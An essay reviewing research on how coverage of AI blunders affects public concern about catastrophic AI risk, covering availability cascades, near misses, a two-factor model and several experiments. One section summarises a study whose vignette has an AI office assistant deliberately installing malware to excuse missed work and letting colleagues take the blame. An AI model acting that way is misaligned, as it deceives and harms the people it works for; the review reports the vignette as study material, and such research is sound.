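A story about an AI blunder reduces coverage of catastrophic risk only if it replaces that coverage. If a newspaper's only AI reporter covers Google's AI search answer recommending glue on pizza instead of a new test of whether models can help people make weapons, readers hear less about catastrophe. If the glue story replaces celebrity news, they hear as much about catastrophe as before, and perhaps more if the reporter ends with a paragraph on larger dangers.

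### Examples that come to mind

The main argument for priming starts from the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman identified. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can bring it to mind. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) suggests, for example, that most Americans think industrial waste is a much greater danger to them than the millions of deer that wander onto roads, because journalists report on waste dumps constantly and rarely mention deer.

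Blunders give people vivid memories of AI going wrong in small ways. On the simplest reading of the availability heuristic, these memories should only make people expect more silly mistakes. For a blunder like the glue recipe to make catastrophe seem likelier, people have to see the two as the same kind of failure.

People sometimes connect a single event to a larger risk. *Hurricanes Increase Climate Change Conversations on Twitter* (2023) found that tweets about climate change rose by 80 per cent in regions that a hurricane had hit, and by as much as 200 per cent after the largest storms. The increase faded fast and did not spread far. It also showed more attention to climate change, but not necessarily more worry. The connection is easier to make for hurricanes than for chatbot errors, because scientists and reporters have spent years explaining how a warmer climate affects storms, while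 few people have heard an explanation of how an error such as miscounting the letters in a word relates to human extinction.

Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, described how a whole society can come to share such a judgement through a self-reinforcing process they called an availability cascade. It has two parts, which usually work together. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt the view that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people express the popular view to win approval or avoid blame, even if they privately doubt it. Either way, each person who speaks up makes the danger easier for others to bring to mind, which persuades more people to speak up.

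Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste there between 1942 and 1953, covered it with earth and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. A school and a neighbourhood were later built there. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and frightening stories spread through the local press. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door to organise protests, and her group later planned to carry coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. President Carter declared an emergency in August 1978. Two years later Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

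According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies found no abnormal health trends among Love Canal residents, and nobody proved that the site had posed a significant risk. People who doubted the danger at the time risked being accused of joining a cover-up. Yet even in their account, the Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting a law before the story became national news in 1978, so Love Canal looks like a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that moves an issue up the policy agenda.

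A campaigner could try to use an AI blunder to raise public concern, as Lois Gibbs did with the toxic waste at Love Canal. Kuran and Sunstein call such campaigners "availability entrepreneurs" and point out that many sincerely believe in the danger they publicise. Raising concern with an AI blunder would be much harder than at Love Canal, where residents feared for their children, because most people who saw Google's AI suggest putting glue on pizza laughed.

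Laughter can also start a cascade that lowers concern. If everyone at a dinner table is making fun of chatbots, a guest who thinks AI might kill us all may keep quiet, and the others then conclude that nobody sensible thinks so. Kuran and Sunstein note that the same process can suppress concern about serious dangers. Their theory also allows two societies with the same information to settle on very different beliefs, as when the French accept nuclear power and Americans fear it. The theory can explain why a blunder might have a large effect, but not whether it would raise or lower concern.

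Some researchers doubt that mental shortcuts best explain how people judge risk. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argued in *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein, that people's views of risk express their cultural outlook more than they reflect errors of judgement. If so, someone who distrusts large companies will take a Google blunder as proof of recklessness, while someone who admires inventors will dismiss it, even if both remember it easily.

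### What people judge a government by

Political scientists also use "priming" more narrowly. For Iyengar and colleagues, it means that news coverage changes the standards by which people judge a government. Scheufele (2000) treats it as an extension of agenda-setting, since both depend on what the news has made prominent. After the broadcasts in New Haven, participants rated President Carter's handling of particular problems and his performance overall. In the second experiment, the correlation between his defence rating and his overall rating was 0.88 among people who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among the rest. In the first experiment, defence stories also strengthened this correlation (0.59 against 0.38), but they nearly eliminated the correlation between his defence rating and his perceived competence (0.03 against 0.58).

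If the effect extends to AI, a month of stories about wrong answers could lead people to judge AI companies, or a minister responsible for AI, by whether chatbots get their facts right. A company that fixed its chatbot's spelling would look responsible even if it had done nothing to keep more powerful systems under control. People might think catastrophe is as likely as they did before, but that belief would matter less when they decided whom to trust or vote for.

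Iyengar and colleagues suggested that priming works through linked ideas in memory. When a news story brings one idea to mind, related ideas become easier to recall. A chatbot's mistake could likewise make catastrophe easier to think of, but only for people who already connect the two.

### Near misses

Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin study how people respond when a disaster nearly happens, and their work suggests that such an event can either lower or raise concern. Dillon's *Close encounters* defines a near miss as an event in which someone has a real expectation of disaster but escapes it by chance, such as when a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city. Residents can conclude from the same facts either that the city is safe because it came to no harm, which the researchers call a "resilient" reading, or that the storm almost destroyed the city, which they call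 a "vulnerable" reading.

When a failure causes no visible damage, people tend to feel reassured. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argued that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that information about past near misses can lower people's sense of danger and make them less likely to protect themselves. The effect weakens or reverses if the information draws attention to the harm that almost occurred. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

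People also differ in whether they tend to find a small failure reassuring or alarming. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures this tendency. Scores helped predict how people responded to a near miss in a fictional disaster. Two people could therefore read the same article about a chatbot's mistake and come away with opposite impressions of how safe AI is.

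Most blunders are not near misses in the strict sense. Nobody expected a disaster when ChatGPT miscounted the r's in "strawberry", and the glue answer risked a stomach ache at worst. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, uses the term more loosely for small failures that occur in everyday business and cause no immediate harm, which fits blunders better. The research still gives reason to expect that a harmless failure will reassure people unless someone explains what it could have led to. Experts gave that kind of explanation for Google's AI Overviews when they told the Associated Press about people searching in an emergency, although they had poisoning and snake bites in mind rather than extinction.

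Everyday use of chatbots may reassure people for a related reason. Weber describes experiments in which people chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine cards in ten paid $10 and the rest paid nothing, so both decks were worth $9 on average. When told the odds, 72 per cent of people chose the safe deck, but only 24 per cent did when they had to learn the odds by drawing cards. Weber's explanation is that people who learn from experience give most weight to recent events, and a rare bad outcome usually hasn't happened recently.

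Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns about its mistakes from experience, but she knows about extinction risk only from descriptions. She sees dozens of silly mistakes and no catastrophes, and each harmless mistake may add to her impression that AI's failures are harmless. Weber's account also implies that this confidence is fragile, because people who learn from experience overweight a rare event when it does occur. One serious incident might therefore undo years of reassurance.

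### A two-factor model

Many of these mechanisms turn on whether people take a blunder as a sign that AI is weak (an inference about ability) or that its makers don't control it (an inference about control). A simple model shows how the two combine:

perceived catastrophic risk = *c* × *e*

Here *c* is a person's estimate of the chance that AI becomes very capable, and *e* is their estimate of the chance that it escapes human control if it does. A single blunder can lower *c* by making AI seem less able and also raise *e* by making it seem harder to control. The numbers below are invented.

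| | AI becomes very capable (*c*) | It escapes control if so (*e*) | Perceived risk (*c* × *e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blunder | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| After, if the inference about control dominates | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| After, if the inference about ability dominates | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

In both outcomes the person has become less impressed by AI and less confident in its makers, yet perceived risk rises in one and falls in the other. Writing *c*′ and *e*′ for the estimates after the blunder, perceived risk rises when

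*e*′ / *e* > *c* / *c*′

When control dominates, *e* grows by a factor of 1.67, more than the 1.33 needed to offset the fall in *c*. When ability dominates, *e* grows by a factor of 1.33, but it would need to double because *c* has halved. In general, offsetting a percentage fall in *c* requires a larger percentage rise in *e*.

The effect also depends on a person's starting estimates. Someone who already puts *e* at 0.9 can raise it only to 1, so if a blunder lowers her *c* by more than a tenth, her perceived risk must fall. An engineer who has watched AI do his own job, and is certain that it will become very capable, may not lower *c* at all after seeing it make a spelling mistake. That leaves only the inference about control, which can raise his estimate of the risk or leave it unchanged. This is a more precise reason to expect blunders to alarm people who already take powerful AI seriously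 more than they alarm everyone else.

Opposite inferences can nearly cancel out in a poll. If concern about catastrophe rises from 0.12 to 0.15 in half the public and falls from 0.12 to 0.08 in the other half, the average only falls to 0.115. Experiments that show people an AI's mistake can help establish which inference is more common.

The model leaves out catastrophes that don't require a very capable AI to escape control. People might use AI deliberately to build a weapon, or a government might rely on an unreliable system to warn it of missile attacks. If *w* is the perceived chance of catastrophe when AI stays limited, the total becomes

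*c* × *e* + (1 − *c*) × *w*

Suppose *w* is 0.05 before the blunder, so the total is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The blunder then persuades someone that AI is feeble but that officials will trust it anyway, which raises *w* to 0.15. With *c* at 0.2 and *e* at 0.4, the total is now 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20. These numbers are also invented, but they show that concluding AI is feeble may not reassure people if they expect someone to put it in charge of something important.

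Neither formula includes attention, so the model misses any crowding out that leaves people's estimates of *c* and *e* unchanged. The model also omits feeling. Dillon believes that near misses change behaviour by changing how dangerous an event feels, not how likely people think it is. If blunders work the same way, someone's worry could rise or fall after a blunder even if they put the risk at 0.12 both before and after it.

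## Experiments on what people infer from an AI's mistake

In the two-factor model, a blunder changes perceived catastrophic risk by making AI seem weaker or harder to control. Researchers have tested part of the model by showing people an AI's mistake and asking what they now expect of the system. The results are relevant to what people infer from coverage of a blunder, but they cover inferences about ability much better than those about control.

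People often hold a mistake against a machine more than against a person. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, after a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. *Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, reviews the research that followed. People have no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they know nothing about how well either performs. Once they see the advice go wrong, they abandon the algorithm faster than the human, unless the algorithm can learn. People prefer the algorithm under other conditions, such as when they want a numerical estimate.

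Much of that research used simple tools, such as a program that judges whether a product is defective. It mostly compared machines with people and focused less on how silly the mistake was. A consumer blunder stands out because the task looks too easy to get wrong, and we can't tell from algorithm aversion alone whether people punish such a mistake more than an understandable one.

### Failing an easy question

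In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for an AI, a habit they call "human projection". People who judge AI this way would lose more confidence in one that gets seven times eight wrong than in one that misreads a tax treaty, just as a client would with an accountant.

Their model has two parts. People treat ability in a subject as a single quantity, so failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability. People also estimate how hard a task is for an AI partly from how hard it is for humans:

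perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). In a hypothetical case, 5 per cent of people fail a spelling task and an AI fails it 65 per cent of the time. Someone with λ at 0.5 expects the AI to fail 35 per cent of the time, while someone with λ at 1 expects 5 per cent and will be surprised when it fails.

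To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of human participants who got it wrong, then gave them all to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. ChatGPT got 82 per cent right, against 67 per cent for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly everyone answered correctly.

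The researchers then paid 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person had done, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT had done. Each participant tried ten questions and gave a percentage chance that the person or chatbot had answered each one correctly. Those predicting ChatGPT's performance expected it to get about 90 per cent of the easiest questions right and about 65 per cent of the hardest. Its actual success rate was roughly the same at every level of difficulty, so they overrated it on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones.

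The next stage more closely resembled seeing an AI blunder. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a certain hard question, saw its result on a different question, and then estimated again. Failing a question that was easy for humans lowered their expectations modestly more than failing a hard one, by an estimated difference of about five percentage points. Difficulty mattered more after a success, since solving a hard question raised expectations about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

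Raux said in an interview in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025) that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes". In their paper, Dreyfuss and Raux are more cautious about calling this an error. Most users know very little about how an AI works, so how hard a task is for humans may be a reasonable first guess at how hard it is for the AI. They compare this to hearing a foreigner make a basic grammatical mistake and concluding that the speaker is badly educated, which would be a fair guess about a native speaker.

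ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and even in 2025 Dreyfuss and Raux did not present its scores as representative of the best models. The model's age matters less because the finding is about how people reason about a machine's mistakes, which a better machine does not change by itself. Experience with chatbots might change it, though. The participants made their predictions in December 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for about a year, and people who have used chatbots for three more years may have learned that chatbot failures don't follow a human pattern.

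The way a company presents its AI also seems to affect how much people project. In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should solve a problem. People solved 78 per cent of the easier problems and 23 per cent of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the harder set. Half the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, and the other half saw it presented as a "black box". After 60 rounds, 34 per cent of the Morgan group chose the AI for both sets, compared with 15 per cent of the black-box group. The best policy was found by 55 per cent of the Morgan group and 73 per cent of the black-box group.

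That sample had only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, fewer people in the black-box condition also chose the AI for everything, but no more of them made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the lack of improvement to participants misjudging how hard the problems were. If the main result holds, a humanlike chatbot gives its maker an advantage while it performs well, but its silly mistakes do more damage. News stories that describe a chatbot as confused or stubborn may have the same effect.

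### Strange answers to parents' questions

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with a real product, the chatbot on ParentData, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster. The chatbot matches each parent's question to one of the answers that the site's staff have checked. The answers are sound, but the chatbot sometimes gives one that belongs to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to install the seat and advice on the best brand of baby food are both useless, but the baby food answer is a much stranger misunderstanding.

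The researchers searched the chatbot's real conversations for pairs of answers that were equally useless but where one was clearly stranger. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in that way, and five pairs qualified.

In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read three helpful exchanges and then two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable mistakes for 451 participants and strange ones for 454. Trust in the chatbot fell in both groups, but the fall was 75 per cent larger among those who saw the strange mistakes. Participants then chose between a free link to the chatbot and one to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who saw understandable mistakes, 49 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of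 the first group and 1.3 per cent of the second used it. These are roughly 15 and 6 people, too few to be strong evidence.

This experiment comes closest to how people encounter a viral blunder, because reading somebody else's exchange with a chatbot is much like reading a screenshot. It suggests that the glue-on-pizza answer became notorious, when many duller recipe mistakes did not, because no human cook would have misunderstood the question that way.

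However, everyone in the experiment saw two useless answers, so the ten-point gap measures only the added effect of a mistake being strange. The full effect of seeing a blunder could be larger. Participants had also just read three good answers, while someone who knows a product only from a post mocking it has no good answers to weigh against the mistake.

### A null result with diagrams

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but did not find this effect. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The simplest diagram was a chain of three boxes, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. They made the tool fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the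 most complex diagrams.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who thinks the tool will succeed half the time and doesn't mind risk should bid 25 cents.

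Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The kind of failure made little difference. People who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw it fail on complex ones bid 25, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

| | Dreyfuss and Raux, mathematics | Dreyfuss and Raux, parenting | Anthis and colleagues, diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
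| What people saw | One result on one question | Three helpful answers, then two useless ones | Ten attempts with one, three or five failures |
| Contrast | Questions that about 9% or 77% of people fail | Strange or understandable misunderstandings | Simple or complex diagrams |
| Sample | 425 who saw ChatGPT fail | 905 | 577 |
| Outcome | Stated chance of success | Trust, choice of link, later use | Money bid to use the tool |
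| Result | Easy failures lowered expectations about 5 points more | 39% chose the chatbot after strange answers, 49% after understandable ones | No significant difference |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because participants had different information. In the mathematics experiment, people saw a single result, so the difficulty of the question was one of their few clues to ChatGPT's general ability. In the diagram experiment, they watched ten attempts and saw a summary of the tool's success rate, so they had little reason to infer its ability from the type of failure. A viral screenshot is closer to the mathematics experiment because it comes without a success rate.

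The contrast between easy and hard was also weaker for diagrams. A question that 9% of people fail is much easier than one that 77% fail, whereas a chain of three boxes and a fork of seven are both fairly simple drawings. In the groups that saw five failures out of ten, the "easy" half ended at the difficulty where the "hard" half began.

The results may also depend on what the researchers measured. When Anthis and colleagues asked people how much they expected AI to help them, failures on easy tasks did lower expectations more than failures on hard ones (p = 0.036). This is weak evidence, since the test was one-sided and a two-sided test would give a value of about 0.07. Still, it raises the possibility, which the researchers also suggest, that people can think less of a tool without changing what they would pay to use it. In the parenting experiment, switching to the articles was free,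 so even a small loss of trust could change people's choice.

The diagram experiment could also easily have missed a penalty for silly mistakes as large as the penalty for two extra failures. Two extra failures lowered bids by only two or three cents, while the experiment was designed to have more than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about five cents.

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by separating two things: how well a tool's pattern of success matches people's expectations, and how clearly people can see that pattern. A calculator is nothing like a human mind, but people know what it can do and don't distrust it for being unable to hold a conversation. A tool that fails only on simple diagrams is odd, but its pattern is easy to learn. Consumer chatbots are harder to learn because their mistakes seem unpredictable. If this explanation is right, unpredictable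 mistakes should reduce use more than the diagram failures did, and the researchers propose testing this next.

People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did respond to silly mistakes. Those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five on complex ones, and about nine cents less than regular followers of AI who had seen the same simple failures. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result held after they corrected for multiple comparisons. It fits the social amplification framework's prediction that familiarity weakens a signal, and it suggests that blunders most affect the views of people who hear little else about AI.

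### From one AI to all of them

A low opinion of one chatbot affects views of AI catastrophe only if people extend it to other systems. Longoni and colleagues found that people readily generalise one AI system's failure to other AI systems, and do so more than they generalise one person's failure to other people. They call this tendency algorithmic transference. They report 13 preregistered studies, mostly about government services, with 3,724 participants.

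In one study, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or, for the second group, a person) doing such calculations for the state of Kentucky was to get them wrong. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant who had read about the algorithm would give a higher rating than one who had read about the person about 60 per cent of the time.

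The effect was nearly the same size in a nationally representative sample (0.35) and among people who worked or had trained in computing and technology (0.34). In another study, the effect did not vary with scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI. Ignorance alone is therefore unlikely to explain it, though the researchers note that their test did not cover everyday experience with products such as voice assistants.

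Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI systems are much alike. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing such work in different states at an average of 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing the same work. Statistically, this belief accounted for most of the gap in predicted failures. It fits a long-established finding in social psychology that people see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own.

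Two changes removed the effect. When the researchers told participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had little in common, the predicted failure rating for a new algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, not significantly different from the rating for a person. A general dislike of algorithms cannot easily explain this drop, because the dislike should have persisted however varied the algorithms were. In a different study, a new algorithm that only assisted a person who made the final decision was rated 4.30, compared with 5.39 for one that decided alone.

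A supplementary study compared failures by an algorithm, a person and a brand. Participants expected another algorithm to repeat the failure (5.14) more than they expected another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21) to do so. Readers may therefore think less of every chatbot if they blame AI for telling people to eat glue, but only of Google's if they blame Google. The cheese recall, which hurt innocent producers, would then be a better guide to how people react when they blame AI than when they blame Google.

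These studies don't show how much one story changes people's views, because they had no comparison group that gave ratings without reading about a failure. The failures were also serious. One story involved the loss of home care, and another involved a couple who filed for bankruptcy after a false accusation of fraud. Participants also generalised between systems that did nearly the same job, which is a much smaller step than generalising from a chatbot that can't spell to a future system that might escape human control.

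If people do take that step, transference could lower concern about catastrophe by spreading the inference about ability, or raise it by spreading the inference about control.

### An assistant that sabotages its office

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence on the inference about control. It reports two experiments, with 720 and 684 American participants, about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant followed normal procedure. In the other, it deliberately installed malicious software on the company's equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues were blamed for poor work. Half the participants read that the assistant was an AI, and half that it was human.

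The participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to behave badly. In one question, they rated how likely it was to do something illegal even if an authority figure told it not to, which comes close to rating whether anyone controls it.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked about chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. Sabotage by one assistant raised the rating for bad behaviour from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants, so people generalised from one assistant in both cases. The difference between the two increases was not significant (p = 0.07), so this experiment did not establish a double standard.

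In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the questions were about AIs and humans in general. Sabotage by the AI raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, while sabotage by the human hardly changed the rating for humans in general (4.05 to 4.15). Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge all AIs for the actions of one. They suggest this happens because AIs seem more alike than humans do, which would agree with Longoni and colleagues, but they did not test this explanation.

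Participants thought worse of humans than of AIs throughout, even after reading about the AI saboteur. People already know that some humans are malicious, so one more malicious human assistant doesn't change their view of humans. Their opinion of AIs started higher and had further to fall. The asymmetry may therefore shrink as AI misconduct becomes familiar.

The story is also closer to a serious incident than to a consumer blunder. The AI in it causes harm on purpose to get out of work, which takes some cunning, so nobody would read it as evidence of stupidity. The results may apply to Bing's insults, which many readers saw as bad behaviour, but there is no reason to expect them to apply to an AI miscounting the letters in a word.

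### Why a silly mistake is poor evidence of weakness

Concluding that AI is weak because it made a silly mistake is less justified now than it was in 2023. Researchers describe AI's abilities as a "jagged frontier" because it fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at some they find extremely hard. By late 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture concerns large sets of simple equations of which 99 per cent can hold at once. It states that finding a solution that satisfies even 1 per cent of them is NP-hard, meaning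 at least as hard as a large class of notoriously difficult problems. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, describes how his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, then spent weeks trying to understand the proof. She had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. OpenAI also released a version of the proof that a computer can check.

The day before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that consumer chatbots were getting election rules wrong. According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, a consultancy tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for a nonprofit group, using real voters' questions. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of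 date, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Companies whose chatbots get voting questions wrong have also built AI that can prove mathematical conjectures. OpenAI's ChatGPT gave a wrong or outdated answer to one voting question in ten, and Anthropic's Claude did so for one in three. Yet OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and Aaronson reports that a startup, Physical Superintelligence, used an internal Claude model to prove a quantum computing conjecture he had helped pose in 2009. Anyone who judged the two companies' technology by its answers about registration deadlines would have badly underestimated it.

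Part of the explanation is that the Erdős result and the quantum computing proof both came from models that ordinary users could not use. A consumer chatbot's mistake is weak evidence about a stronger model in the same company's laboratory, though people may treat the two as one because of algorithmic transference. The tasks also differ, since a chatbot needs this year's rules to give a correct registration deadline, whereas a proof can be checked line by line.

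Bayes' rule shows how much a mistake should lower someone's confidence:

odds that AI is strong after the mistake = odds before × (chance that a strong AI makes it ÷ chance that a weak AI makes it)

Suppose a woman thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak. From what she knows about clever people, she assumes a strong one would misspell a common word 1 per cent of the time. She assumes a weak one would do so 20 per cent of the time. On those assumptions, after seeing a misspelling she should put the chance that the chatbot is strong at about 5 per cent. If a strong chatbot in fact makes the mistake 10 per cent of the time, the right answer is 33 per cent. The numbers are invented, but Dreyfuss and Raux describe the same error of judging a chatbot by what is true of people.

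She can infer even less from a viral blunder, because she didn't choose the conversation at random. Suppose a strong chatbot gives an absurd answer once in 100,000 conversations and a weak one once in 1,000. Over ten million conversations each, the strong one produces about 100 absurd answers and the weak one about 10,000. Somebody will almost certainly post one in either case, so the existence of the screenshot is nearly useless for telling the two apart. The voting test is more informative because it counted the right answers as well as the wrong ones.

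A chatbot that gets one voting deadline in ten wrong is still unreliable about deadlines, however good its maker's models are at mathematics, and people who rely on it may lose their vote. A blunder may also be fair evidence that a company released a product too early. But unreliability at one task doesn't show that AI is too weak to be dangerous.

News of AI's successes could correct that conclusion, and the mathematics experiment suggests that people respond strongly when an AI does something hard. But they have to recognise that it is hard. Anyone can see that "strawberry" is an easy word, but very few readers can tell how difficult the Unique Games Conjecture was. Blunders are therefore more likely than proofs to shape what people think AI can do, even though proofs are far better evidence of what the strongest systems can do.

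### Trust, use and moral judgement

The experiments measured whether people expected a correct answer, trusted a chatbot, clicked on a link, paid for a tool, predicted that another algorithm would fail, or thought AIs were likely to behave badly. Longoni and colleagues also found that people were less inclined to apply for government benefits after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's. These outcomes matter to companies and public agencies, but none of them can be used to measure concern about catastrophe.

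People who distrust a chatbot can still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Among the 61 per cent who chose the articles after strange answers, some parents may have thought the chatbot too stupid to help, which would give them a reason to worry less about AI. Others may have found it unpredictable and a little sinister, which would give them a reason to worry more.

Another difficulty is that participants judged systems that exist now, or that a state might soon use, while catastrophic risk depends mostly on what AI may become. People can think today's chatbots are hopeless and still expect later ones to be formidable, especially if they have watched chatbots improve. The two-factor model requires people's estimates of future systems, but the mathematics and parenting experiments measured only their views of present ones.

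Apart from the three-week count of visits to the parenting chatbot, the researchers recorded responses within minutes of the mistake, mostly from Americans paid to take online surveys. They did not ask any of these people how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how much it worried them or whether they wanted laws to prevent one.

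## Experiments that set one AI risk against another

Other researchers have shown people news about one kind of AI risk or another, then asked them directly about AI catastrophe. These experiments arose from a dispute over whether discussing extinction makes people less concerned about AI's present harms, and vice versa.

### The distraction dispute

The dispute intensified in mid-2023, after the extinction statement. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Distraction Argument: focusing on hypothetical catastrophes diverts attention and resources from harms that AI is already causing. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru also questioned motives, saying that the people who talk up extinction also invest heavily in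 AI companies. Britain's House of Lords was milder. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though its committee did not rule out catastrophe.

Some people who fear extinction have the opposite complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has said that small present-day issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

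A survey can test both complaints. If the critics of extinction talk are right, people who read warnings about extinction should care less about bias, misinformation and job losses than people who did not. If Yudkowsky is right, people who read about bias and job losses should care less about extinction. One complaint could be right and the other wrong. Yudkowsky's is more relevant to blunders, because a blunder is also a small failure in the present.

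### What extinction headlines did to other concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' prediction in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to suit the data.

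Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so the sets would differ in subject but not tone.

In February, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood with impact, so from May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the estimated effects of the existential-risk headlines, in points on each scale. Bold figures remained statistically significant after a correction for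 testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| The same, on a 1–10 scale | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
| The same, on a 1–10 scale | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
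| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential disaster, and there is little sign that they made it seem less capable of immediate harm. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are above zero, but only one of those six is significant. That estimate, from February, suggests some priming between AI risks, since warnings about extinction also made AI seem more capable of immediate harm.

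The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which only just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The fall did not recur in the June experiment, which deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. A calculation from the June P values rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales. Still, the difference between −0.42 in May and +0.11 in June is larger than chance would usually produce. Half of the May participants were British, so a national difference might explain it, but nobody has tested this.

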